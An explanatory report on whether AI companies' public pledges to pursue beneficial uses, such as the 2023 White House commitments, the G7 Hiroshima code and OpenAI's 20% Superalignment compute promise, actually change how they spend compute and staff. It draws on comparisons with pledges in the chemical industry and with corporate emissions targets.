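# Do AI companies' pledges to pursue beneficial uses change where they spend compute and staff?

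## What have AI companies promised to do for society?

A beneficial-use pledge is a public promise by an artificial intelligence (AI) company to develop or deploy its systems for problems that matter to society, such as disease, climate change or cyber defence. The best-known pledges date from 2023 and 2024. Most came at the request of governments, in documents that deal mainly with safety. Hardly any include figures, and customers also pay for some of the promised benefits, such as better medicines and protection from hackers. It is therefore hard to tell whether a company that signed a pledge did anything it would not have done anyway.

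The most relevant companies are the frontier labs, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The usual American examples are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Which models count as "frontier" depends on the definition. In *Our mission*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, includes any general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. Pledges to pursue beneficial uses are hard to assess mostly because these models are general-purpose. A lab trains one model, and its customers then use it to write advertisements, fix software or read papers on tumours, so it is seldom obvious which of those uses the lab trained it for.

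Besides staff, a lab has to divide up its compute, the computing power needed to train, test and run AI models. People in the industry measure compute in chips, in chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) or in the electrical capacity of the data centres that house the chips. Labs use R&D compute to run experiments and train new models, and inference compute to run finished models, mostly for customers, as when a chatbot answers a question. The two uses compete because a chip cannot serve customers and train a new model at the same time.

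A pledge could in principle affect either R&D compute or inference compute. A lab that trains a model to predict protein shapes spends R&D compute on it, and a lab that gives cancer researchers free use of its chatbot spends inference compute. A lab that only publishes a web page about the hospitals that buy its product may spend no compute beyond what the hospitals paid for.

### The pledges on beneficial uses

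On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight voluntary commitments, listed in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The first seven cover testing, security, the labelling of AI-generated content and research on risks. The eighth is to "develop and deploy frontier AI systems to help address society's greatest challenges".

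The wording below the heading is weaker. The companies "agree to support research and development" of frontier systems that "can help" with such challenges, including climate change, the early detection and prevention of cancer, and cyber threats. They also promised to support training for students and workers, and to help citizens understand the technology. Supporting research could mean almost anything, and doesn't require putting a system to use as deploying it does. Nearly any capable general-purpose model can help with cyber defence or with reading scans, so on a generous reading, a lab keeps this promise by training its next model and selling it.

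The eighth commitment sets no amount, deadline or baseline for measuring change, and it makes nobody responsible for checking whether the companies keep it. The closest thing to a date in the document is a general clause under which the companies intend all eight commitments to last until regulation covers substantially the same issues. The sixth commitment, by comparison, requires the companies to publish a report for every significant new public release of a model within its scope, and anyone can check whether the report exists. Outside researchers have since tried to score the companies on the commitments, but they had to decide for themselves what would count as keeping the eighth.

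Commentators at the time paid little attention to the eighth commitment. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Ee and O'Brien went through questions the companies had left open, such as when to release a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download. They also wondered how much force any of the promises would have without legislation, but they did not discuss the eighth.

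In September 2023 the White House announced eight more signatories: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. They committed to "develop and deploy advanced AI systems", with "advanced" replacing the July document's "frontier". The change may be accidental, but it affects what counts. Where the July document mentions particular models, it applies only to generative models more powerful overall than anything then on the market. Read strictly, that excludes specialised systems such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, which is probably the best-known example of beneficial AI. The drafters probably did not mean to exclude it, but a company that counted such work towards its July promise would be relying on the document's intent rather than its stated scope.

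Five days after the July announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum. Their joint announcement, published by Google as *Frontier Model Forum*, listed "supporting efforts to develop applications" for society's greatest challenges as the fourth core objective, with almost the same wording for its examples as the White House document. The founders gave no amount or deadline for this objective. They do not seem to have planned any work on it either, since the announcement's three areas of focus for the first year were best practices, safety research and information sharing.

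Beneficial uses later disappeared from the objectives too. A later version of the Frontier Model Forum's website lists four core objectives, all about safety and security. All that remains of the old fourth objective is a hope that safe systems can "meet society's most pressing needs". One innocent explanation is that the industry body specialised and left products to its members. Even so, the companies dropped a beneficial-use objective without penalty and, as far as one can tell, nobody remarked on it.

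On 30 October 2023, G7 leaders agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, following talks that began at the Hiroshima summit that May, according to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*. Action 9 of the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* uses a stronger verb: developers are to "prioritize the development of advanced AI systems" for the world's most serious problems, with climate, health and education as the main examples. A lab that took this literally would sometimes have to give chips to a malaria project before a commercial one. But the code does not specify what should receive lower priority or by how much, and again there is no deadline or baseline.

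No company signed the G7 code when the G7 leaders issued it. Governments "call on" organisations to follow the code, and companies volunteer to do so. Inflection AI, for example, published *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, which reproduces action 9.

The Hiroshima code has a reporting system, which is the closest any of these pledges comes to having a compliance check. The G7 asked the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, to find ways to monitor the code, and in February 2025 the OECD launched a yearly questionnaire for companies. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* says one part covers the advancement of human and global interests, which is where action 9 belongs. The first 19 organisations to report, in April 2025, included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Fayston Preparatory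 School. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* does not list Amazon, Meta or xAI among them. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* counts 25 reports by the end of the first round.

The OECD checks little of what organisations report. Under the rules in its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff confirm that an organisation comes from an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links, but they "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". The OECD can remove an organisation from its list if the information turns out to be false, but somebody else would have to discover that. A lab can therefore have its report on climate or health work published in full without anyone asking what the work cost or whether the lab had planned it before the code existed.

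The widest group of frontier developers to make the pledge did so at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies and institutes agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included all seven of the original White House signatories, as well as Cohere and IBM from the second round. The newcomers were G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, France's Mistral AI, China's Zhipu and Elon Musk's xAI. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

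At the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, AI companies promised "to develop and deploy frontier AI models and systems" to help solve the world's biggest problems. This promise comes at the end of the introduction, as the last item in a list of "current best practices related to frontier AI safety". The full text, available as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), includes a deadline, resources and disclosure for safety but none of these for beneficial uses. The signatories agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France, and promised "sufficient resources" for assessing and containing severe risks. They also promised to be open about how they carry out the numbered paragraphs, which do not include the promise about the world's problems.

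Companies have also signed broader and vaguer letters. TechRadar's *Tech giants sign pledge to develop AI "for the good of humanity"* describes one in which more than 280 companies, including OpenAI and Salesforce, accepted a "collective responsibility" to "maximize AI's benefits and mitigate the risks". It is hard to think of anything a company could do that would clearly break this commitment.

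### Promises of compute, money and legal purpose

AI companies have also made more specific promises of other kinds. One is the safety-compute pledge, a public promise to give a stated share of computing power to making AI systems safe. The best known is OpenAI's, for 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023. Safety research aims to make models behave as intended and to prevent serious harm, so a company could keep such a pledge in full without applying AI to medicine or any other beneficial use.

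The safety-compute pledge matters here because it specified a share of compute. Outsiders can ask what total the share refers to, which years it covers, and whether the researchers received it. Staff who were due the chips know if they didn't get them, and some may say so. A promise to "support" or "prioritize" can't be checked this way, because no particular quantity of chips would count as too little. A safety-compute pledge is therefore a fair test of how much a lab's public promises affect the way it allocates compute. If even a pledge with a figure moved few chips, there would be little reason to expect more from a pledge without one. However, a lab that kept a numerical pledge might still ignore a vague one.

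Pledges of money also come with figures, and the largest is the OpenAI Foundation's promise of $25 billion for health and for protecting society against harm from AI. Money is easier to trace than a share of compute, since a grant's recipient can confirm that it arrived. But a grant can pay for scientists at a university, for example, without changing what the lab's own researchers and chips are used for. When a lab gives credits for its own models instead of cash, it is giving away inference compute, valued at a price the lab sets.

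Anthropic and OpenAI are also public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Such a company can make profits like any other, but its certificate of incorporation (its founding legal document) must name a specific public benefit. For both companies, this is roughly that advanced AI should benefit humanity. Directors must balance this purpose against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of other people the company affects. This is the only one of these promises backed by company law, but it is also among the vaguest. A board could give half of the company's chips to medicine, or none, and argue either way that it had struck the balance. Shareholders with a large enough stake can challenge that in court, but patients cannot.

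### The White House Accord of September 2026

The most prominent recent promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Donald Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new official term for AI in general.) The executives were Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai; Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg; Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman; Elon Musk, for xAI; and Jensen Huang, for the chip maker Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed earlier pledges in 2023 and at Seoul, did not sign the accord.

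webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces long passages of the accord. The companies commit to "four layers of controls and audits". They are to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment, with attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to make sure models do not break into other people's systems. An internal team is to check that these controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator is to check them again. An independent board committee is to receive all the reports and see that the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, and accepted that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law one day.

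Those passages don't mention beneficial uses or commit a share of compute, staff or money to any purpose. The closest they come is an opening phrase about building "a positive future for the American people and the world". Press accounts of the Accord are consistent with this. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes internal controls, audits and board oversight, and adds that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) notes that the companies already had several of the practices in place. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Trump called the pact "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start".

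The companies' emphasis has shifted, for example on cyber defence. In 2023 they said they would build AI for purposes that included "combating cyber threats", but the 2026 passages mention cybersecurity only as a risk from the models themselves. The Accord does provide for an outside auditor, which no beneficial-use pledge has ever had, but the auditor's job is to check controls, not how companies allocate their chips. The 2023 commitments still stand, at least on paper, because the companies meant them to last until regulation replaced them, and the Accord is not regulation.

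## How can an outsider tell whether a pledge changed anything?

A pledge changed something only if the company then did things it would not have done otherwise. The part of an activity that would not have happened without the pledge is called its additionality. Measuring additionality requires knowing what the company would have done had it never signed. Nobody can observe that, not even the company's managers, so an outsider has to estimate it from other evidence.

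An outsider can start by comparing the company's spending before and after the pledge. Suppose a lab spent 4% of its R&D compute on health and climate projects in the year before it signed, and 10% in the year after. The pledge may have caused the increase, but so may other changes over the same period, such as models getting better at biology, drug companies starting to pay for them, and rival labs starting health teams. If the share was already rising before the lab signed, some or all of the increase would probably have happened anyway.

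Totals are even more misleading than shares. If a lab triples its compute and still devotes the same share to health, its health compute triples even though its priorities haven't changed.

### Comparing signers with non-signers

A group of similar companies that did not sign is a better guide to what would have happened without the pledge. The figures below show the average share of R&D compute that each group spends on health and climate. They are invented, since labs rarely publish real ones.

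| | Year before the pledge | Year after the pledge | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs that signed | 4% | 10% | +6 points |
| Labs that did not sign | 3% | 7% | +4 points |
| Estimated effect of the pledge | | | +2 points |

The non-signers' share rose by four points without any pledge, so the signers' share would presumably have risen by about four points without one too. That leaves two points to attribute to the pledge. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It compares only changes, so the two groups can start from different levels, but it assumes that they would have changed by the same amount if nobody had signed. Data from earlier years can partly test this assumption. If the signers' share was already growing faster than the non-signers' before the pledge, the extra two points are probably a continuation of that trend.

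However, companies choose whether to sign, and data from earlier years can't show what they were already planning. A lab that has already decided to open a large health division can promise one without changing its plans. If labs like that are the ones that sign, the comparison will make the pledge appear to have caused a decision made before it. The bias can also run the other way. A company with a poor record may sign to protect its reputation, and its poor results will then make the pledge look useless or even harmful.

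Another problem is relabelling, which means counting work already planned, or done for commercial reasons, towards a pledge. Suppose the signers in the table had for years spent 2% of their compute on protein research and listed it as general science, then listed it under health after signing. Their true share would have risen from 6% to 10%. That is four points, the same as the rise in the non-signers' share, so the pledge would have had no effect. An outsider who saw only the published categories would still calculate an effect of two points. Relabelling need not be dishonest, since most of the pledges are loose enough to cover work already under way, and the work itself may be excellent.

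This method is hard to apply to frontier labs because few comparable labs didn't pledge. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all accepted the White House commitments on the same day in July 2023. xAI did not, but it launched only that month, so it has no record from before the pledge, and it made a similar promise at Seoul ten months later. Chinese labs work under different laws and with fewer advanced chips, so they are a poor guide to what Google would have done had it not pledged.

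Even perfect data on so few companies could not rule out luck. Suppose five of six labs signed a pledge, and the one that didn't had the smallest increase in compute and staff for beneficial uses. If the pledge did nothing and the labs ranked in random order, that would still happen one time in six. If three labs signed and three did not, the signers would take the top three places by luck one time in 20. Social scientists usually want a result to be at least that unlikely before they rule out chance, so even the most one-sided ranking of six labs would only just meet their standard.

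An outsider can still look for changes within a single lab. The best evidence would be a project that used a lot of compute, that customers would not have paid for, and that began soon after the pledge with no sign of earlier planning. An outsider could also compare the lab's work on purposes it promised to pursue, such as cancer detection, with its work on scientific purposes it did not mention. If both grew at the same rate, the pledge probably made little difference. Neither kind of evidence would be proof, but both would be more informative than a list of good projects.

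### What happened to pledges in other industries

Industries with more companies and better records allow a proper comparison between companies that made a pledge and companies that didn't. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) makes this comparison for the American chemical industry. The industry's trade association created Responsible Care in October 1989, after a decade in which an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands and public opinion of chemical companies fell. Every member of the association had to adopt the programme's ten principles and six codes of practice.

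Like the AI pledges, the codes required companies to have certain staff and procedures but not to achieve specific results. They listed more than 100 practices in all. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much. Companies assessed their own progress and reported it to the association, which had never expelled a company for falling short.

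The study was possible because of a legal requirement unrelated to the pledge. Since 1987, American factories above a certain size have had to report their toxic emissions to the government. King and Lenox therefore had figures for both members and non-members from before and after the programme began. They followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms until 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, estimated what a facility of a given size and line of business would normally emit, and scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below that level.

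The firms that joined Responsible Care were larger and better known than the others, and they polluted more than one would expect from their size and products. Perhaps firms with the most to hide, or the most to lose from another accident, wanted the protection of a respectable programme. A simple comparison of members' and non-members' emissions would therefore have been biased against Responsible Care.

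So the researchers compared rates of improvement instead. Once they had allowed for size, sector and similar differences, non-members' emissions fell faster after 1990 than before, by about 11 percentage points a year. Members' improvement sped up by only about two points, so the estimated effect of membership, calculated as in the invented table, is minus nine points. The whole industry's emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period, so a typical member could have seen a large drop in its own emissions and credited Responsible Care.

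The finding that Responsible Care members improved more slowly than non-members is uncertain. In a separate test on the years after 1990, which removed all permanent differences between firms, members still improved more slowly, but the gap was not statistically significant. King and Lenox therefore advise caution about claiming that the programme slowed its members' improvement, and are more confident that it did not speed it up relative to non-members. They also suggest that Responsible Care may have helped by drawing attention to companies outside it, which then cleaned up. In that case, non-members don't show what would have happened without the programme, and comparing members with them understates its benefits. The same could happen in AI if a lab that had signed nothing started a health programme because its rivals had promised one.

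A second approach is to check whether companies treated a pledge as a commitment. In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, issued a statement on the purpose of a corporation in which 181 chief executives committed to delivering value to customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022), in *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, collected more than 600 documents covering the next two years from the 128 public companies that signed. They reasoned that a company that meant to change its purpose would change the documents that define that purpose.

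Of the 105 companies that updated their governance guidelines in those two years, only nine changed the wording on corporate purpose, and 57 kept wording that put shareholders first. Apple updated its guidelines on the first anniversary of the statement and kept a sentence about serving the long-term interests of shareholders, with no mention of anyone else's. Shareholders also submitted more than 40 proposals asking signatories how they would put the statement into practice. The 26 companies that received them opposed all of them. Most replied that signing the statement did not require them to change anything, and none agreed that it did.

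These documents are better evidence of intentions than of effects. A company could treat its workers better without amending its guidelines, and one that wants to defeat a shareholder proposal has a reason to play down what it has promised. Still, a company that says its pledge requires no change is either admitting that the pledge is empty or claiming that it was already keeping it. Either way, by the company's own account, the pledge changed nothing. According to *An assessment of the business roundtable's corporation purpose redefinition*, executive pay rose significantly in the years after the statement, while evidence of gains for other stakeholders was very limited.

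Companies sometimes stop mentioning a pledge even when it has a number and a deadline, as corporate emissions targets do. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) followed 1,041 companies whose targets ended in 2020. They counted only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of a company's direct emissions or of the emissions from the energy it bought. By 2021, 633 companies (61%) had met their targets, 88 (about 9%) had reported missing them, and 320 (31%) had stopped mentioning them.

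Finnair, Finland's national airline, was in the last group. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) reports that Finnair's 2020 target had disappeared from its financial statements by that year, and that the airline had new targets for 2025 and 2045. Some companies replaced a dropped target with a more ambitious one, so not every disappearance was a failure. But Jiang and colleagues could calculate the results for companies that had dropped a target to cut absolute emissions, and 63% of those companies would have missed it.

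The researchers found no significant reaction from the stock market, the press, shareholders or environmental rating agencies when companies failed to meet their targets. Announcing the targets, by contrast, had improved companies' press coverage and environmental ratings. Only three of the 88 failures reached the news, and all three companies had disclosed them in their own reports. Shares in two of those companies, Kraft Heinz and FedEx, fell by roughly 6% and 4% relative to the market around the time of the coverage. Two cases are weak evidence, but a manager who read about them might well conclude that dropping a target quietly is safer than reporting a failure.

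The 61% success rate doesn't measure how much the targets themselves reduced emissions. A company can pick a target that it expects to reach anyway, and the study was not designed to estimate what the same firms would have emitted without a target. Another reason for caution is that companies whose targets disappeared cut their emissions by about as much as companies that met theirs.

The emissions study gives some idea of which pledges companies keep. Firms that received more press coverage of their emissions met their targets more often, and fewer targets failed or vanished in countries with a freer press. Cost probably matters too, since success was most common in fields that emit relatively little, such as health care and finance, and least common in energy and materials. These are only correlations, and one of them suggests that scrutiny may not be enough. Companies met fewer targets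 in countries that require environmental disclosure or put a price on carbon, because more of the targets disappeared. Jiang and colleagues suggest that firms under pressure may prefer to drop a target rather than miss it.

Whether a pledge works may depend on whether anyone can impose a penalty. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with American nuclear operators' own programme, which Joseph Rees judged highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The operators' institute twice passed its assessment of a plant to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King adds that the more effective programmes often use third parties to check compliance, and have a way to revise their rules. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that by October 2002 the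 chemical industry had replaced Responsible Care's old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification.

The beneficial-use pledges have few of these features, since they lack figures, deadlines and penalties. Compute is also expensive, and a lab that took such a pledge seriously would give up compute that its own researchers and customers want. If the other industries are any guide, labs will probably do the cheap parts and whatever they already planned to do.

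### Scores for the White House commitments

The most thorough attempt to check AI companies against their promises is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It scored all 16 signatories of the 2023 commitments, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the text, such as whether a company supports training for students and workers. A company earned a point if its own public documents contained enough evidence by 31 December 2024. Leaks, press reports and outside analyses did not count.

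Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76% and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. They blame much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments.

Companies scored 52% on average, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. Average scores for individual commitments ranged from 17% for protecting model weights to 92% for labelling AI-generated content. The labelling average was the highest partly because companies whose main models produce no sound or images got those points automatically.

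Companies averaged 35% on the eighth commitment, which concerns society's greatest challenges and has three indicators. Nine companies earned the point for supporting research and development of frontier AI for problems such as climate change and cancer, and eight earned the point for education and training. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology, so the highest score was 67%. The table gives the results for the six largest developers in the study.

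| Company | All eight commitments | Eighth commitment | Evidence on research and development |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 67% | Work with Color Health to speed up cancer patients' access to treatment |
| Anthropic | 80% | 0% | None found |
| Google | 77% | 67% | Projects supporting researchers in health care and energy management |
| Microsoft | 73% | 67% | AI for Health, a philanthropic programme for researchers |
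| Meta | 67% | 67% | Climate work with Carnegie Mellon University |
| Amazon | 67% | 33% | Drug and energy work, which the researchers rejected as commercial |

(The paper gives two sets of totals for Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The table uses the ones that match the itemised scores. The main text has all three slightly or considerably higher, with Anthropic and Microsoft level with OpenAI.)

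The scores in the table measure what companies had published, not how much they do for society, so Meta's large lead over Anthropic doesn't show that Meta does more good. Anthropic's zero on research means that the researchers found no suitable document, and its models or staff may still have contributed to medicine. The researchers also rejected Anthropic's free courses, because they taught people to use its Claude models and were not aimed at students or workers in general. A company that did a lot but published little could score lower than one that did less and publicized it more.

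The scores also don't reflect the size of a project. IBM got one research point for committing $30 million worth of technology and services to water management, and OpenAI got one for its work with Color Health, whatever that cost. A lab could spend ten times as much on such work, or a tenth as much, without changing its score.

The scores have no baseline, which is their most serious problem for anyone asking whether a pledge changed anything. Meta earned two points on the eighth commitment, one for climate research and one for a free course on deep learning. The sources for both date from 2022, before the White House commitments existed. Meta may well have continued the work, and the point for supporting such research may be fair on a literal reading, but the commitment can at most have kept existing projects going.

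Wang and colleagues tried to guard against relabelling. They refused Amazon the research point because its services to companies developing drugs and saving energy were "commercial by nature". This is a sensible distinction, but it is hard to apply consistently. They gave Palantir the same point for a partnership in which an energy company uses Palantir's software, although that arrangement also looks commercial.

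There is also no comparison group, since all 16 companies had signed. The paper does compare early and late signers. The seven that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 42.5%. The early group had only about two months longer to act, and the researchers suspect that its business practices already suited the commitments better, which would be the selection problem again. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% and the other ten companies 39%, but membership itself earned points for sharing information.

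Eighteen months after the first companies signed, Wang and colleagues carefully searched the signatories' public documents and found evidence for only about half of what the companies had promised, and for about a third on the eighth commitment. They recommend that future commitments come with a public report, for example after six months, partly to clarify whether companies acted differently because of the commitments. The scores run only to the end of 2024, so they exclude later programmes.

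The reports that companies now file with the OECD on the G7's Hiroshima code come closer to that recommendation because they follow a schedule, but they still can't show whether the pledge changed anything. The first round came 18 months after the code, so there are no earlier reports to compare it with. Without checks on substance, a company could also present a relabelled project as a new one. If companies reported the compute and staff behind each project every year, the figures could eventually show a trend, but there would still be none from before the pledge.

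## What became of OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute?

OpenAI's safety-compute pledge of July 2023 is the best-documented test of whether a lab keeps a promise about compute. Less than a year later, OpenAI dissolved the team at the centre of the pledge, and people close to the team said it had never received close to the promised amount. OpenAI said it was still keeping its promise.

### The promise

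On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist and co-founder, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. Alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend. The team aimed to work out within four years how to do this for superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) describes a plan to build an automated researcher roughly as good at alignment as a human, then use vast amounts of compute to scale up its work. If the plan went well, the project would need far more chips in its later years than at the start.

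The announcement contains two versions of the pledge. After introducing the team, OpenAI commits "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Later it gives the period as the next four years and the purpose as "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", and adds that it expects many teams to contribute.

Leike explained the terms in interviews that summer. He told Daniel Filan (2023), in *24*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, that the compute was for "this effort, or to the effort of aligning superintelligence". On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rob Wiblin raised a listener's worry that a fifth of the compute secured so far might soon look small beside OpenAI's total. Leike replied that "secured" covered everything OpenAI had access to and everything it had ordered, which was a lot. He thought the pledge should be compared with OpenAI's earlier spending on alignment, which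 it would far more than triple, rather than with its spending on making models more capable. When Wiblin suggested that the new team would have an extraordinary amount of compute per person, Leike objected that the compute was for the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team".

Many people overlooked that the pledge covered only compute OpenAI had already secured. Wiblin introduced the interview by saying that OpenAI would give the project over 20% of its computational resources. The South China Morning Post wrote of 20% of the computing power OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which readers could easily take to include chips it had yet to buy. Leike's post at the launch, quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023), probably added to the confusion by saying "20% of compute is not a small amount".

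### What the team received

Sutskever and Leike announced their resignations within days of each other in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for quite some time (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He also wrote that his team had sometimes struggled for compute over the previous few months.

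The fullest account, Jeremy Kahn's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024), appeared four days after Leike's resignation and drew on half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. They said that OpenAI reviewed its compute budgets every quarter and never gave the team anything close to 20% of the July 2023 stock. Between reviews, researchers could ask for "flex" compute, extra capacity for new projects, but managers routinely turned the team down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. About 25 people were still on the team when OpenAI told them it was disbanding the group and moving them to other work.

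The team did have some compute, and in December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, as a small-scale stand-in for humans supervising superintelligence. But one of Kahn's sources said the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Kahn's sources are not ideal witnesses, because they were anonymous, had a grievance, and all knew the dispute from the team's side. They said they feared losing their jobs or their shares in OpenAI. The company's exit agreements at the time let it take back shares from former staff who criticised it. Others have said much the same under their own names. William Saunders (2024), who had resigned from OpenAI, told a Senate committee that the team's leaders and many key researchers left after struggling to get the resources they needed. According to heise online's *AGI*, TechCrunch also reported that OpenAI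 had often refused requests for a fraction of the promised compute, though TechCrunch may have spoken to some of the same people. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions and has published no figure that would contradict the account.

In 2026, the New Yorker published a more precise figure in an investigation based on internal documents. According to Tech Brew, the magazine found that the team had received only about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on its oldest hardware. If that percentage refers to the number of chips, the team's share of actual computing power would have been even lower, because older chips are slower.

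### What OpenAI said it had promised

In July 2024 five senators wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about safety at the company (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). They first asked whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment "to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety". If so, they asked what steps it was taking, and if not, what percentage it was giving to safety research.

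The senators had misquoted the pledge. They left out that it covered only compute OpenAI had already secured, which made the promise sound much larger. They also changed its purpose from superintelligence alignment to AI safety in general, which made the pledge much easier to keep.

OpenAI's reply again limited the pledge to compute it had secured by July 2023. The company said it had committed at least 20% of that compute to AI safety over several years, and had always meant this to cover safety work across the company rather than one team. It didn't say how much it had used so far. NDTV left out the July 2023 limit, reporting the reply as a promise of 20% of OpenAI's computing resources. It also reproduced a post in which Altman promised "at least 20% of the computing resources" to safety efforts across the entire company, which left out the limit too.

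OpenAI was right that it had not promised all the compute to one team. The original announcement mentions many teams, and Leike had made the same point to Wiblin months before the dispute. There is much less support for the claim that the promise covered all safety work. OpenAI had described the new team's work as an addition to its existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer and to deal with misuse, bias and disinformation. Leike told Wiblin that work on current systems would continue separately, as part of the ChatGPT product.

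The difference matters because OpenAI has to do a lot of that other work anyway. A company with a popular chatbot needs to stop people from tricking it into giving dangerous answers and watch for abuse. Counting the compute for those jobs towards the 20% would be relabelling, so under the broad reading, OpenAI might have kept its promise without moving any compute to the problem it had announced.

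### A fixed promise in a growing total

Even if OpenAI had given every promised chip to superintelligence alignment, those chips would soon have supplied only a small share of its compute. Let C be the computing that the chips secured by July 2023 could do in one year, and suppose OpenAI's total triples each year. The totals for the four years of the pledge are then C, 3C, 9C and 27C, which add up to 40C.

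OpenAI never specified whether it meant 20% of C once or 20% of C every year. If it meant once, and spread the compute evenly over four years, the project would get 5% of C each year. In the second year, that would be 0.05C out of a total of 3C, or 1.7%. If it meant 20% of C every year, as when a lab sets aside a fifth of its chips and leaves them running, the project would get four times as much. Many people thought OpenAI had promised a fifth of all the compute it would ever have, and the table shows that reading too.

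| Share of OpenAI's total compute | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of C once, spread evenly | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 20% of C every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 2% |
| 20% of the growing total | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The most generous interpretation therefore amounts to ten times as much compute as 20% of C every year, and 40 times as much as 20% of C once. One of Kahn's sources said the team was never told which of the two narrower versions applied, or whether OpenAI might provide only 1% or 2% in each of the first three years and the rest in the fourth. In that last case the final instalment would be 14% to 17% of C, which by then would be only 0.5% to 0.6% of OpenAI's total compute.

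Tripling is a realistic assumption. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, gave its data-centre capacity as 0.2 gigawatts (GW) in 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and about 1.9 GW in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) treats these as year-end figures and converts them into the equivalent number of H100s, Nvidia chips that researchers often use as a unit of computing power. Newer chips do more work for the same electricity, so OpenAI's compute grew faster by this measure, about fourfold a year.

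The next table repeats the calculation with those figures. Nobody outside OpenAI knows C, so the table uses the capacity at the end of 2023. A fifth of that capacity is 0.04 GW, or about 20,000 H100s. A quarter of that share is 0.01 GW, or about 5,000 H100s.

| | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 0.2 GW | 0.6 GW | 1.9 GW |
| 20% once, spread evenly, as a share of capacity | 5% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
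| 20% every year, as a share of capacity | 20% | 6.7% | 2.1% |
| Computing power in H100s (Epoch AI's estimate) | 100,000 | 400,000 | 1.7 million |
| 20% once, spread evenly, as a share of computing power | 5% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| 20% every year, as a share of computing power | 20% | 5% | 1.2% |

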